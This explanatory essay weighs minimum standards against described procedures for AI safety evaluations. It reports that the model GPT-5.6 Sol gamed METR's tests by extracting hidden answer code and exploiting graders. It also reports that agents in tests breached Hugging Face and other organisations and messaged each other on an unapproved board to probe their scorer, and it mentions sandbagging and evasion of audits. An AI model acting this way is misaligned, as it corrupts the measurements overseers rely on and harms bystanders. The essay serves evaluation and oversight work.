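# Minimum standards and described procedures in AI safety evaluation

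## What an AI safety evaluation is and which parts of it a rule could fix

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. People use the results as evidence about safety. In most evaluations, testers give the model questions or tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol or breaking into a practice computer network, and grade its responses. Some evaluations look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. Others examine the AI company's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains.

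People who want the results of AI safety evaluations to be taken seriously disagree about how to achieve that. Some want a minimum standard, which is a requirement set in advance that an evaluation or the organisation running it must meet before the result counts. Others think a described procedure is enough, where evaluators set out exactly what they did and readers judge the result. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what an evaluation involves, because a standard could apply to very different parts of it.

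Developers, the companies that train the models, do much of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, describes a routine in which internal teams first assess how dangerous the model's capabilities are, then whether the safeguards are adequate, and outsiders may confirm or supplement that work. The outsiders are private evaluators and government institutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July with a family of three models, covers tests by OpenAI's staff and by outsiders including SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit), Irregular (a security lab) and the UK's AI Security Institute.

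The developer acts on the results. OpenAI rates its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model rates High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, so the policy required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group made a recommendation based on a confidential safeguards report, and the company decided to release the models. The system card, a kind of model report, includes a public summary of the safeguards report.

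### One evaluation, step by step

One of the biology tests behind that High rating shows the usual sequence.

An AI safety evaluation starts with a danger. OpenAI, for example, hypothesized that a would-be attacker without training would get stuck in the laboratory for lack of hands-on knowledge of why an experiment failed and how to fix it. If that hypothesis is wrong, evaluators will learn little about the risk from even a perfect test of troubleshooting skill. For this reason, *Best Practice* (2026) has evaluators write down why they are testing and precisely what they mean to measure before they run any tests. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

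For the tasks, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset called ProtocolQA and made them open-ended, which is harder and closer to real work. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the bad outcome and asks for the fix. These protocols are well known and a model may have been trained on them, so OpenAI also built a separate test from 52 protocols that are not available online.

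The next step, elicitation, is the least familiar and probably the one where most can go wrong. It means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A model that refuses a question in a plain chat window may still be able to answer it, and a determined attacker will try more than one wording. So evaluators may rewrite prompts, give the model tools, let it reason for longer, train it further or use a version without safety filters. If they tune too much on the test questions themselves, the score overstates the model's ability because it reflects practice on those questions. The Network's guidance therefore splits the questions into separate sets: a handful to explore with, typically 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

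In an example protocol from 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI models can do on their own, gave a working test for how much elicitation is enough. If another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance, the evaluator stopped too early. Because nobody can prove that no other team could do this, OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound.

Scoring also involves choices. On another of OpenAI's biology tests, a 60-question quiz on tacit laboratory knowledge, models sometimes refuse to answer. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.4 scored 65% without adjustment for refusals and 83.8% when OpenAI treated them as questions the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI's warning line for the test is 80%, so the same answers fall above or below it depending on how refusals are scored.

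The score then has to be compared with something. For the protocol questions, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs sit the same test and used the 80th-percentile expert score, 54%, as its threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, scored below that, at 43.5%, but on the other three tests of the same danger the best of the new models scored above the thresholds. OpenAI added that two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with real people might lead to a different conclusion. It settled on High as a precaution, a judgement based on several imperfect tests that no single test could have determined.

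The last step is the report. For this test, the system card gives the number of questions, their source, the human comparison group, the threshold and the score. It gives much less detail about the prompts and tools OpenAI tried in order to get that score.

### Five things a rule could fix

Somebody who calls for "standards" in evaluation may have any of five things in mind.

A rule could specify **what is tested**, for example by requiring every developer to test whether its models can help with biological weapons. Required tests protect only against the dangers they cover. METR's 2024 protocol dealt with AI systems acting on their own, and METR states there that the protocol would miss a model whose superhuman skill in a narrow science could help create novel weapons.

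A rule could fix **how the test is run**: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring. The 2024 protocol had provisions of this sort, such as a computing budget worth at least twice what a human would cost for the same task. Such a rule can look complete because it specifies the scoring formula exactly, yet still leave open what counts as a success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the criterion (what makes an answer good) from the metric (the formula that turns graded answers into a number), and warns that practitioners confuse them.

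Other rules would fix who runs the test and under what conditions, but not the test itself. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about outside evaluators who work inside a developer. Under its terms, the developer may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. Rules could also cover how much time the evaluator gets. According to NPR, SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's later model Astra, while the Forum's own voluntary standard, AEF-1, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and follows it, but still chooses its own methods. A rule could also require accreditation, in which an authorised body recognises an evaluator as competent.

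Another part of an evaluation is **what result counts as passing**. OpenAI currently sets its own thresholds, and some are better supported than others. Its virology threshold comes from the scores of 36 experts. Its threshold for predicting how well a modified virus shell will package is a correlation of 0.600, which OpenAI calls preliminary and bases on expert guidance. A regulator could set these thresholds instead, but it would also have to specify much of how the test is run, since a threshold means little if the tester can move the score by 19 points by changing how it treats refusals.

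Last, a rule could fix only **what is reported**. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, under which a model report should disclose what the tests cover, how the evaluators conducted them and how the results informed decisions. Such a rule is the least demanding of the five and the closest to a described procedure, though a list of compulsory disclosures is also a kind of minimum standard.

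### Three answers from one set of runs

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what is at stake in fixing even a single scoring rule.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks that take a human expert two hours several times faster than the expert would.

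To get the figure, METR uses a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which it enlarged to 228 in January (METR, 2026). It paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It tunes the model's set-up on a small development set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. METR (2026) explained in a March post on its statistics that every attempt counts as either a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

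Pass-or-fail scoring has no box for a model that gets the right result by illegitimate means, and Sol did this a lot. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. Three treatments of those attempts gave three results:

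| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The spread is so wide because a few long tasks can change the horizon a lot. METR's 2024 protocol illustrates this with a simpler formula than today's fitted curve. It sorted tasks into levels, each four times as long as the one before, added up the success rates across levels to get a total L, and set the horizon at 4^L / 60 hours. One of its sample models had success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, which sum to 3.34 and give a horizon of 1.7 hours. If the scorer reclassified every attempt at the sixth level, which contains the 16-to-64-hour tasks, from failure to success, L would rise by one and the horizon would quadruple to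 6.8 hours.

Each way of handling the runs in which Sol cheated also has a flaw. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

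A fixed scoring rule produces a single number. METR's rule counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours. A reader who saw only that figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted. A regulator could just as consistently have chosen to count cheating as success, which would have given over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR instead described what it did and published all three estimates, stating that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It already regarded anything above 16 hours as unreliable on this suite, which rules out two of the three point estimates and much of the interval around the 11.3-hour estimate.

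Even with the scoring fixed, the result could have depended on the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions, which METR suspects also affect how often a model cheats. The UK institute used different tasks and recorded cheating attempts in 12% of Sol's samples, slightly below the 15% for the previous model.

Three numbers and a warning are no use to anyone who needs to check a model against a limit. METR could not judge risk from its own measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as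 robust formal oversight. Two weeks later OpenAI summarised the evaluation in its system card, mentioning the unusually high rate of cheating and METR's doubts about the result but omitting all three numbers.

### The two positions

The government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluators should communicate their methods, choices and justifications, but they have not agreed on how flexible a template for doing so should be (*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

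Supporters of a minimum standard would argue that the evidence used to decide whether a powerful model is released to the public must meet requirements set in advance. In their view, the developer controls access and has most of the bargaining power, so an evaluator with no minimum to cite will accept whatever time and terms it can get. They would add that few readers can tell from a description whether a method is sound, and that testers who may choose how to score after seeing the results can pick the scoring that gives the conclusion they or their clients want. They would expect a rule that binds everyone beforehand to prevent this and to make results comparable across companies.

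Supporters of described procedures argue that testing methods are still changing too much for detailed rules. NIST, the US standards agency, planned its own draft standard on AI testing without detailed prescriptions for this reason. On this view, a rule written today locks in today's mistakes, and evaluators will keep following it after it has stopped measuring anything. In the case of Sol, the rule produced a tidy figure even though the measurement had broken down, and outsiders could see the breakdown only because METR described it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the Canadian government, argues that full disclosure allows a clear assessment of an evaluation's quality and limits, and lets other evaluators repeat it where that is feasible. A certificate that the evaluation met the minimum standard would not give outsiders enough information to do either.

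## What a minimum standard for evaluations requires

A minimum standard is a requirement fixed in advance. Unlike with advice, an outsider with the right records can tell whether an evaluation met the standard, and failing to meet it has consequences. For example, a regulator might disregard the result, or an institute might refuse to add the test to its collection.

Some documents called standards set no minimum that a system could fail to meet. For example, the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, lists a technical specification from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, on how to evaluate the quality of an AI system. Developers can learn from the specification, but it deliberately leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because they vary from system to system.

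### Four kinds of minimum

A minimum can apply to the result, the method, the evaluator or the safe conduct of the test.

A minimum on the result is a pass mark. A regulator might rule, for example, that a company cannot sell a model that scores above a certain level on a virology test unless it adds safeguards. Pass marks are familiar from product testing, where a manufacturer who prepares badly for a crash test will probably fail it, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer who puts little effort into elicitation gets a low score, which makes the model look safe. A pass mark on its own therefore rewards weak testing, so whoever sets one also has to decide how hard the evaluator must try to elicit the capability.

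That decision is a minimum on the method, which could set the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each or the amount of elicitation. Sample sizes are easy to specify and check, but elicitation is harder. An inspector could easily check that evaluators spent 200 hours on it, but they might have spent those hours badly. METR's working test, that no other team could quickly improve the model's performance, is closer to what matters, but the only way to check it is to have another team try.

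The Frontier Model Forum reports that no prescribed standards exist yet for outside assessments, and that without technical standards, assessors can end up with study designs too different to compare. A standard that set only the sample size would not make them comparable, because small changes in the prompt can also affect a model's performance.

A minimum standard for evaluators covers their competence, independence and access, but not which tests they run. Evaluators can hire qualified staff and refuse financial ties to the developer, but only the developer can grant access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If a rule binds only evaluators, those with poor access can only refuse the work or disclose the problem. According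 to Fortune (2026), the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access.

Even a rule that binds developers is hard to write. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside a developer, warns that it may be hard to anticipate every form of access these evaluators will need, and that granting new access too quickly can expose sensitive systems.

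A minimum standard for safe conduct protects people who are not involved in the test. It might limit which systems an AI agent can reach, ban some methods or set conditions under which testers must stop. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends settling all of this beforehand, along with the testers' authority and the evidence they must keep, mainly because readers cannot interpret findings without knowing what the testers were allowed to do. A more urgent reason emerged in 2026, when agents in two developers' evaluations broke into other organisations' systems.

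### From a standard to a certificate

After one party writes a requirement, another has to test products against it, and a third may certify that a product met it. Heat alarms in Australian homes, for example, can be tested against a British standard, BS 5446-2. Once a laboratory has evaluated an alarm against that standard, the manufacturer can seek certification from ActivFire, a scheme run by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO's *TS009 Heat Alarms* (2021) sets out what the scheme needs before it recognises the product. The certifier can therefore rely on a test written by people who never have to see the alarm. Accreditation applies to the laboratory or certifier, not to any particular alarm.

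Standard-setters are already working on AI. NIST plans to submit its draft on AI testing to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, as a proposed voluntary standard. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI. OpenAI takes part in that committee and in a consortium led by NIST, according to the company's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. OpenAI's staff know the technology well, but the company has an interest in requirements that its own models can meet.

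In US policy debates, the likely certifiers are called independent verification organisations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe one as a licensed, expert-led body that assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. They place another body above these organisations, either standalone or inside a regulator, to decide which ones qualify and check that they still do. California passed a law in September 2026 that gives this job to a state agency. Organisations must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods.

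Kalkar and colleagues note that state and federal authorities have not yet fully established the criteria or made them consistent with one another. California can recognise a certifier as competent before anyone has settled what it should certify, which is the reverse of the order for heat alarms.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what accreditation might involve. Individual auditors would earn a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add endorsements in areas such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organisations would qualify through their credentialed staff and their quality management. People without the credential could still take limited roles in an audit, partly so that the field can train more people.

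An evaluator could lose its accreditation for doing bad work, and Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body with the power to revoke it. A model's certificate could lapse even if nobody had done anything wrong, because a developer can change the model, its safety filters or the software around it at any time. By contrast, a heat alarm that passed in March is much the same in June.

Kalkar and colleagues would therefore attach each finding to a particular version, purpose, set of users and operating environment, and would have the verifier list what the review did not cover. An updated version would need a new review. A favourable finding for a model used to draft emails would not cover the same model when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They would have auditors state the assumptions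 behind each finding and treat the finding as expired when a key assumption fails. This would require someone to monitor the model for as long as the certificate remains valid.

### The UK institute's entry requirements

The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, lists the minimum requirements authors must meet before the institute will add an evaluation to its suite for autonomous AI systems. The institute does not accept a submission that misses even one of them.

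Many of the requirements concern software. Authors must build the evaluation in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework, follow a template for the files and pass automated checks on the code. They must include a canary string, a fixed sequence of characters that helps researchers check later whether the evaluation has ended up in a model's training data. Scoring must be fully automatic, which rules out any evaluation that needs an expert to read the answers. Custom tools and scorers need their own tests, since a bug in a scorer could corrupt every result.

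To meet the quality-assurance requirement, authors must supply a log in which a frontier model or a human completes at least one sample (a single instance of the test), or one sample per category if the evaluation has distinct categories. This helps to catch broken tests. When a model scores zero, it may lack the ability, or the task may be impossible because a file is missing or the scorer rejects the right answer. A success shows only that the completed sample is possible. An author could submit 100 samples in a single category, 99 of them broken, and still satisfy this clause. Other checks make that less likely. Authors must also run the evaluation on a frontier model and read the logs for faulty tools and connection errors, and someone from the institute reviews the submission.

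A separate list of recommendations covers most of what determines whether a test measures anything dangerous. Black and colleagues urge authors to ask an expert in the field how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier. They advise measuring one capability at a time and making the tasks hard enough to stay useful for 12 to 24 months. For elicitation, they recommend building a custom agent if it would materially improve performance, but the institute does not require this for entry.

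This division makes sense for an admissions process. A script can check for a canary string, and a reviewer can open a log file, but two experts could disagree about whether the author has elicited the model well enough. Anyone who has to enforce a standard will be similarly tempted to require what is easy to check, with the risk that more important items become only advice.

### AEF-1 and the conduct of evaluators

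Evaluators wrote AEF-1, which governs how they work. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists staff from METR, SecureBio and RAND among the speakers at the forum's launch. SecureBio's account of how it applies AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, disclosure and sensitive information.

The terms on independence are the strictest. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its findings, and it does not let any developer have organisational or financial control over its work. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses these payments. METR goes further and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies have, however, given METR access to their models and free use of them, so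 even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access.

SecureBio seeks access to a model as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards. If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. The assessment can still go ahead, as it did with OpenAI's Astra even though SecureBio had little time. In practice, the access part of AEF-1 works much like a described procedure, because the evaluator reports the shortfall and readers decide how far to discount the result.

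The disclosure terms are fuller. SecureBio reports which evaluations it ran, the software, tools and settings it used, the results, and which versions of the model it had and for how long. Developers see the report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues summarise AEF-1 as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. METR disclosed such a constraint in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

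Judging by SecureBio's account of AEF-1, an evaluator could run a poor test, with leaked questions and careless prompts, and still comply with the standard by describing both accurately. SecureBio lists three of its own practices as additions to AEF-1. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest, which can reveal whether a model has already seen the other tasks. It also bars companies from training on its evaluations, and it gives them only summary scores so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

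### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence each audit can support. An audit in their sense examines the company as well as its models, because an auditor who sees only that a model looks safe in isolation learns little about, say, an unreleased system that staff use internally. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Access ranges from black-box (inputs and outputs only) through grey-box (some view of the internals) to white-box (full access).

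| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Feasible (as of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Now |
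| 2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Sloppy safety practices; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
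| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Higher levels support stronger conclusions. After three weeks at level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor could report having reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At level 3, the auditor could use records of computing use to confirm that the company had made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Level 4 is for cases such as an agreement between the US and China, where each side may expect the other to cheat if it can.

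The requirements on the auditor rise too. Level 1 requires only standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and bars auditors from depending too heavily on one client. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

The levels form a scale, which becomes a minimum standard only when someone requires a particular level. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could set such a requirement when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. They recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. Auditors can already do it, at a cost of very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and it gives better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They also warn that asking auditors for the impossible encourages corner-cutting, which is a good reason not to start with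 level 3.

Level 1 is still a low baseline. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call such an engagement an audit at all. The more serious weakness is that level 1 can miss capabilities that take sophisticated work to elicit, in which case a dangerous model can get a reassuring score. A regulator that adopted level 1 as its entire minimum standard would not address this weakness.

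Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, which might cost $1 million or more. Auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The timetable of early to mid-2026 depended on investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. It was probably too hopeful, because level 2 also calls for accredited evaluators, and in November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues still described standard-setting and accreditation bodies for AI as nascent.

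Auditing is harder at levels 3 and 4. An auditor has to know that the company has not withheld anything important, and even small acts can matter a great deal, such as an employee disabling a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Ruling out a secret training run means accounting for the company's use of computing power, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically difficult to do well. Auditors would also need to monitor continuously, since a company can change its systems the day after a visit.

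Deeper access also gives auditors more confidential information that could leak. One solution is a secure computing environment where auditors can test a model without either side revealing its confidential material. OpenMined has trialled its software for this with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems not in production. Level 4 would add checks on the hardware itself and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. Either level could cost several million dollars a year, and the dates in the table assume that significant investment began soon after January 2026.

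### Evaluations that harmed outsiders

Most of these requirements are about whether people can trust a result, but some evaluations in 2026 did harm while they were still running. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the recent calls for better measurement, evaluation and reporting to a series of breaches by AI agents.

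Describing the procedure afterwards could not have replaced a minimum standard for containment. A description protects readers, who can discount the result of a badly run test, but it could not have protected Hugging Face, a bystander, from the break-in.

Descriptions do help people write better rules. In July, METR published a post on how outside researchers could investigate incidents in which AI agents act against human intent, covering the questions to answer and the access researchers might need. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face breach, published in August, found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

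Under the UK institute's standard, authors should not encourage an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, and Black and colleagues suggest simulation as one way to test dangerous abilities. This safety clause would probably not have been enough, because it governs only what testers ask an agent to do. An agent might attack a real company to learn about its own scorer without any encouragement from the testers.

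A useful minimum standard would therefore have to govern what the agents can reach and require that this be checked. Before the evaluation, someone would try to get out of the test environment, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. Testers would watch the agents during the run and stop it under conditions agreed beforehand. These steps would have a reasonable chance of catching a misconfigured test, whereas a written assurance of isolation would not, because testers who have made a mistake in the set-up will usually give that assurance in good faith.

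Containment can itself make a model look safer than it is, because an agent that cannot reach the internet may perform worse than one that can. Evaluators can recover some of the lost realism with simulated services or saved copies of websites. Black and colleagues already recommend these to stop scores changing as the web changes. Evaluators could also still choose their own tasks, prompts and scoring inside the sealed environment, so the objection that a fixed rule locks in bad methods is much weaker against a minimum on containment than against one on elicitation or scoring.

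## What describing the procedure requires, and how well it is done

A described procedure does not have to meet any particular level of rigour, because readers judge it for themselves. If a developer tested a model on ten easy questions with a careless prompt and reported exactly that, it would have described its procedure well.

Under the least strict version, authors also decide what to include, so OpenAI could summarise METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol without reporting any of the evaluation's three estimates.

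A reporting standard specifies what developers must disclose but leaves the method up to them. A developer whose test was ten easy questions could meet the standard by disclosing the questions, the prompt and anything else required, while one with an excellent test would fail if it left those things out.

### How accountants separate findings from opinions

Accountants offer description and judgement as two separate services, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes a standard for each.

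In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the accountant and the client agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings. For example, a charity might have an accountant compare 50 invoices with its bank records. The accountant might report that 48 matched and two did not, but would not say whether the charity's books are sound. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the accountant gives no opinion or assurance, and the client and other readers draw their own conclusions. Regulators, funding bodies and creditors use these reports, according to the IAASB's page *International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4400 (Revised)*.

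In an assurance engagement, the accountant does give a conclusion. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines this as an engagement in which the accountant gathers enough suitable evidence to reach a conclusion about something measured against set criteria, so that readers can have more confidence in the measurement. For reasonable assurance, the accountant reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, such as that the charity's spending report is accurate. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts more risk and reports only whether anything came up that suggested a material error. If the accountant cannot reach the required level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the accountant must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

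Agreed-upon procedures are a purely descriptive service, but the accountants who provide it must still meet minimum standards. The IAASB requires them to refuse the work if they know that the steps do not suit its purpose. They must also be able to describe the steps and findings in clear terms that readers will not interpret differently. The IAASB's *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018) explained that, for findings, this means accountants who perform the same procedures should arrive at the same results. Rules on professional ethics, quality control and the use of outside experts also apply. IAASB (2026) amended the rules on experts in both standards for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

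Much of an AI safety evaluation would not qualify as agreed-upon procedures. An accountant could accept an instruction to put 52 questions to a particular version of a model, with a particular prompt, and count the answers that match the key. Two accountants would get nearly the same count, with any difference due to randomness in the model's answers. An instruction to get the model to perform as well as it can would not qualify, because two competent teams would try different things and get different scores. A client could replace that instruction with a fixed list of prompts and tools to try. The accountant could then describe the work exactly, but the client would learn less about what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

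AI evaluators also tend to mix the two services in one report. METR's post on Sol describes steps and findings, then concludes that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. An accountant giving such a conclusion would have to state whether it carried reasonable or limited assurance. METR had no such scale, so it explained its doubts in prose.

If the client is the developer, it has a reason to choose steps that its model will do well on. The IAASB's draft notes that the client may instead be a regulator or somebody else who will use the report. An AI regulator could likewise be the client and agree the steps directly with the evaluator.

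### What a report should disclose

The Canadian government's list for AI evaluators is short. ISED, the country's innovation department, proposes that at a minimum they share:

- what the evaluation is for and the uses it applies to
- what they measured and how
- which model they tested and with what settings
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest.

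ISED illustrates the item on uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated the test with different but similar questions, the score could plausibly fall anywhere from 74% to 89%. A rival model that scored 87% may therefore be no better, though a reader who saw only the two scores would probably think the rival was better.

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is far more detailed, with 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues based the first draft on common shortcomings they had seen in model reports, then revised it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

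| Group | Number of criteria | Examples of what the report must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What kind of attacker the test concerns; which scores would rule a danger in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how closely graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards that were on; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
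| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score; its uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, what they scored and how long they had, or why there were none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what would have changed it; how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers, and another three only if a model does. So at most 23 will normally apply to a single test.

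Anyone can use STREAM to grade a published report. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. For elicitation, the report must at least state how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether it had tools or supporting software. Full credit also requires a high level of detail, including how the testers designed the prompts and how much computing they allowed. A report earns one point for meeting both requirements, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and zero otherwise. A report that described the prompts at length but left out whether the model had tools would get zero, because extra detail cannot make up for a gap in the minimum.

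McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every applicable criterion. They give credit only for information in the model report itself, so that outsiders can find all the evidence in one place. If the designers of a test published human scores in their own paper and the developer did not repeat them in the model report, the developer gets no credit for them.

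A full score would not mean that the tests were good. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided that it gives outsiders what they need to discover the flaws. For example, under the criterion on automatic grading, a developer that never checked its grader against human experts can still get full credit by admitting this and briefly explaining why.

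Still, disclosure requirements can change how people run a test. Developers cannot report a confidence interval without calculating one. They may leave out the human comparison only if they explain why and provide another reference point. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep these requirements close to what a rigorous evaluator would already do, and found that many criteria could be met in a few sentences.

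They also tried to reduce the room for interpretation by asking for specifics, such as the question-writers' experience, because almost any sentence would satisfy a general requirement to describe how the developer made the test. Five people used a late draft to score two model reports, and the team then clarified the wording where necessary.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Disclosing every detail of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks could help someone build such a weapon. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets and the methods they used to get around a model's safeguards. It also advises keeping some harmless test questions private, because a developer might train its next model on them. Evaluators can share more with governments and other trusted bodies than with the public, and developers may need the full findings to fix a weakness.

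One of the main reasons to describe a test is to let outsiders repeat it, which they cannot do if the evaluator withholds the questions. ISED suggests publishing how the evaluator made and checked the dataset, possibly with some invented examples. These would help a reader understand the test but not repeat it.

STREAM more formally allows developers to remove sensitive details without losing credit if they confirm in the model report that they gave those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The third party then provides a statement about those details for the report. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this, for example, when developers would have to reveal sensitive methods to show how thoroughly they elicited a model's abilities.

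At that point readers no longer judge the procedure themselves but rely on the third party's word that the hidden work was sound, as in an assurance engagement. An accountant giving such assurance would measure the work against set criteria and indicate how much confidence the conclusion deserves. STREAM only requires a statement relevant to the missing information, which could be anything from a confirmation that the institute received a file to a judgement that the testers' methods were thorough. These statements will probably matter most for tests of the most dangerous capabilities, because those tests will have the most details to withhold.

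### Three model reports against STREAM

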